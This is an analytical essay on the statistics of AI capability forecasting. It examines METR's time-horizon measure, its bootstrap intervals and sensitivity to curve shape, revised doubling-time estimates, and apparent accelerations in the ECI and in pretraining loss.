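The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and 13 models. Most of the task lengths came from timing skilled people.

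The first stage fits a curve to each model separately:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The two fitted parameters are h, the time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR, by March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. Tasks from large families get less weight.

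The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at about seven months. They extended the line and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

The first stage has a p/n of about 0.01 counting tasks, or 0.025 counting families, so the high-dimensional theory predicts almost no trouble there. The ratio is higher for the trend line, which METR fitted to 17 leading models with the original tasks (p/n of 0.12) and 11 after enlarging the suite (0.18). A residual bootstrap of that line would give intervals 6% to 10% too narrow, but METR resamples something other than the residuals.

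### What the bootstrap redraws

METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task. It refits the curve to the resulting sample and repeats the process many times.

Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals far too narrow, because repeated attempts tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Resampling whole families and tasks keeps these related attempts together, just as resampling whole training runs keeps related checkpoints together.

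METR's intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite. They leave out errors in the task lengths, which every refit treats as exact, and errors in the shape of the curve. The interval on the trend also treats the list of models as fixed, so it doesn't show how the slope would change if the laboratories had released different models.

ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. This widened the intervals on individual horizons by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

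### One model's interval

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's explanation of these error bars, one of the measure's creators says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The interval extends upward by a factor of 4.2 and downward by a factor of 2.7. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, so there were few results to limit how long the horizon could be. A resample that omitted some of the hard tasks the model had failed could give a very high estimate.

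This is ordinary sampling error, and more data reduced it. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 of eight hours or more. The new estimate for the same model was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR's recalculated interval for the old suite differs slightly from the one it first announced. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and the narrower interval doesn't account for error in those estimates.

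### Why the trend is steadier than its points

When horizons span several doublings, the estimated doubling time can be fairly precise even if the horizons at both ends have large errors. On the enlarged suite, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Each horizon is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than that. It would be 213 days if GPT-4's horizon was really at the top of its interval and Claude's at the bottom, and 112 days with the opposite errors.

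Shared errors reduce the slope's uncertainty further. All the models attempt largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite raises all their horizons. If it doubles every horizon, the line moves up by one doubling and its slope stays the same. If the horizons' errors are equally large and every pair has correlation ρ, the slope's standard error is √(1 − ρ) times its value with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

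An interval on the trend includes this benefit only if each refit uses the same redrawn tasks for every model. METR bootstraps the individual horizons separately, so combining those draws into a trend would treat the shared errors as independent and make the interval too wide.

Errors that affect only the newest models distort the trend. If METR overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks enough to inflate Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 50%, while GPT-4's was right, the true doubling time between the two would be 166 days instead of 151. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would cause an error of this kind.

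### How much the curve's shape matters

METR's March 2026 analysis followed the discovery that its fitting mistakenly penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then compared the corrected fit with other reasonable choices, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because its horizon was closest to the limit of the suite.

The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures make the fitted curve much flatter. With few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a greater task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better.

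| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

The last figure is very rough. METR added noise to the task lengths, found that the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR concludes that most of these changes leave the horizons inside their intervals, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. But the changes mostly lower the horizons of the newest models, so they don't cancel out of the trend as an error shared by all models would.

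Using fewer parameters also gave better predictions when METR held out one task family at a time. The best method gave all models the same slope β instead of fitting one for each. The noise from estimating separate slopes outweighed the benefit, even with more than 100 tasks per parameter.

For older models, the choice of curve can shift the estimated time horizon by more than the interval allows. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that tasks from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The estimates for some models with horizons in or near that range moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The flexible curve predicted held-out tasks better, so the original formula probably caused these errors. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

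### Several curves fit the past

An early 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data cast doubt on the second stage by fitting four paths for ability over time: a straight line, two that speed up and one that levels off. Ability is on a logarithmic scale of task length, so the straight line corresponds to METR's exponential growth. All four paths predicted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A bootstrap interval around any one of them would have left out most of the differences between their forecasts.

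A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis used only recent models, and that some of the curves would fit poorly if it included models back to 2019. The reanalyst then added the older models, but the four fits remained close and the conclusion changed little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential because it fitted the 2019 to March 2025 data much better than either linear growth in the horizon or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

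That argues against the crudest alternatives, but mild acceleration is harder to exclude and can substantially change a forecast several years out. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing one parameter for how growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting them to earlier models and predicting later ones. Time horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed acceleration. The best fit to these three used one line for reasoning models, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

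### The doubling time against the outcome

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The next table compares this with METR's earlier estimates. METR calculated the first interval using data on models released up to late 2025, which is more data than the original paper had.

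| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original suite | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged suite | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days | – |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged suite | 89 days | – |
| November 2026 report | New, harder tasks | about 110 days | – |

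The new figure is far outside the interval for the period since 2019, but just inside the enlarged suite's interval for the period since 2023. Part of the difference could come from the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The January enlargement alone had shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by 20%, even though most of the models were the same.

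The original tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so starting the trend line later was enough to produce the November rate without changing the tasks. The long-run interval described average growth since 2019 reasonably well, but it was a mistake to expect that average to continue after growth had sped up. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, so the forecast missed mainly because the underlying growth process changed.

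The change was hard to recognise in time because there were so few models. Suppose growth switches from one doubling every seven months to one every four, a leading model appears every two months, and horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. Even if the old line and the date of the switch were known exactly, the estimated change in slope would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero after six months, with three models, and 4.1 after a year. Kwa and colleagues wrote about six months after the first reasoning model appeared, and could say only that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

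The trend soon underpredicted horizons by a wide margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If the leading horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached 3.4 hours after 346 days, or between 2.9 and 4.4 hours across the interval on the doubling time. At that point, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

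The forecast date for a month-long horizon is also likely to be too late. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, 2.6 doublings short of a month-long horizon (167 hours). Models would reach that horizon in September 2027 at the new rate. Even with the old doubling time of seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028, before the original forecast range begins.

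Ajeya Cotra's wider range did better. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called this much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours is well inside the range. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite. The ends of Cotra's 60% range differ by a factor of 2.7, while METR's nominal 95% long-run interval on the doubling time gives a one-year range whose ends differ by a factor of only 1.5. Cotra's range was wide enough because it allowed for a change in the growth rate, which resampling the tasks cannot do.

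Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts are too high for real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Because that work differs from the benchmark tasks, adding more benchmark tasks would make the benchmark trend more precise without showing how well it applies to messier work inside a company.

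### The ECI trend

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and is fixed at 150 on the scale, gives about 168 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, and Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The scores were about 6 points above the trend, equal to more than five months of growth at that rate.

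The two models come from different developers, but both are far above GPT-5 on the scale, so they share most of the error that comes from extending it. This makes them weaker evidence of a break than two independent results would be. If leading models typically scatter around the trend by 3 points, a gap of 6 is also near the edge of a 95% range. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR treats the ECI as having kept to its trend. Sampling error is therefore a reasonable explanation for this miss, though not the only one.

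METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides separate evidence of a change at one laboratory. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

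The public data points fit more than one trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with different models and lines. A one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. Pairs of points that dprkay took to be two versions of the same underlying model differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, so small gaps on such a chart mean little.

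nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, offered another reading in late 2026. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A line through the best score at each date follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide when each one sped up. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Both explanations involve a change in the process, but they imply different futures. A method that arrived late gives one increase in speed, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could give several.

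### The break in pretraining loss

The clearest break is in pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. This is much closer to the quantity that scaling laws predict. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's measurements for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same held-out code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a line with one bend, in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

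That fit has four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) and at most 13 points, so p/n is at least 0.31. A residual bootstrap would make its intervals at least about 17% too narrow, even before accounting for the search for the best date. The exact factor of seven is therefore unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain the bend itself. Six months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.08, roughly as much as it fell from 2022 through 2025. Random scatter would have to be about as large as that earlier improvement to produce a drop this size, and testing every model on the same text removes one major source of scatter.

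The cause of the change is less certain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model at the bend as the product of two years of research. Several delayed improvements and a larger training run may therefore have arrived together. If so, the steep slope partly reflects catching up, and extending it would repeat the original mistake in the other direction. Results from more models will help distinguish a temporary catch-up from a lasting change, which resampling the existing 13 cannot do.

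A forecast of loss against compute might have been more accurate in this episode than a forecast against the calendar, because it accounts for larger training runs. It would still miss better training methods, and it would not forecast capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

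The two measures also disagreed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the ECI, on METR's reading, did not. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. Even an accurate interval on the loss trend would not have warned a forecaster of either disagreement.
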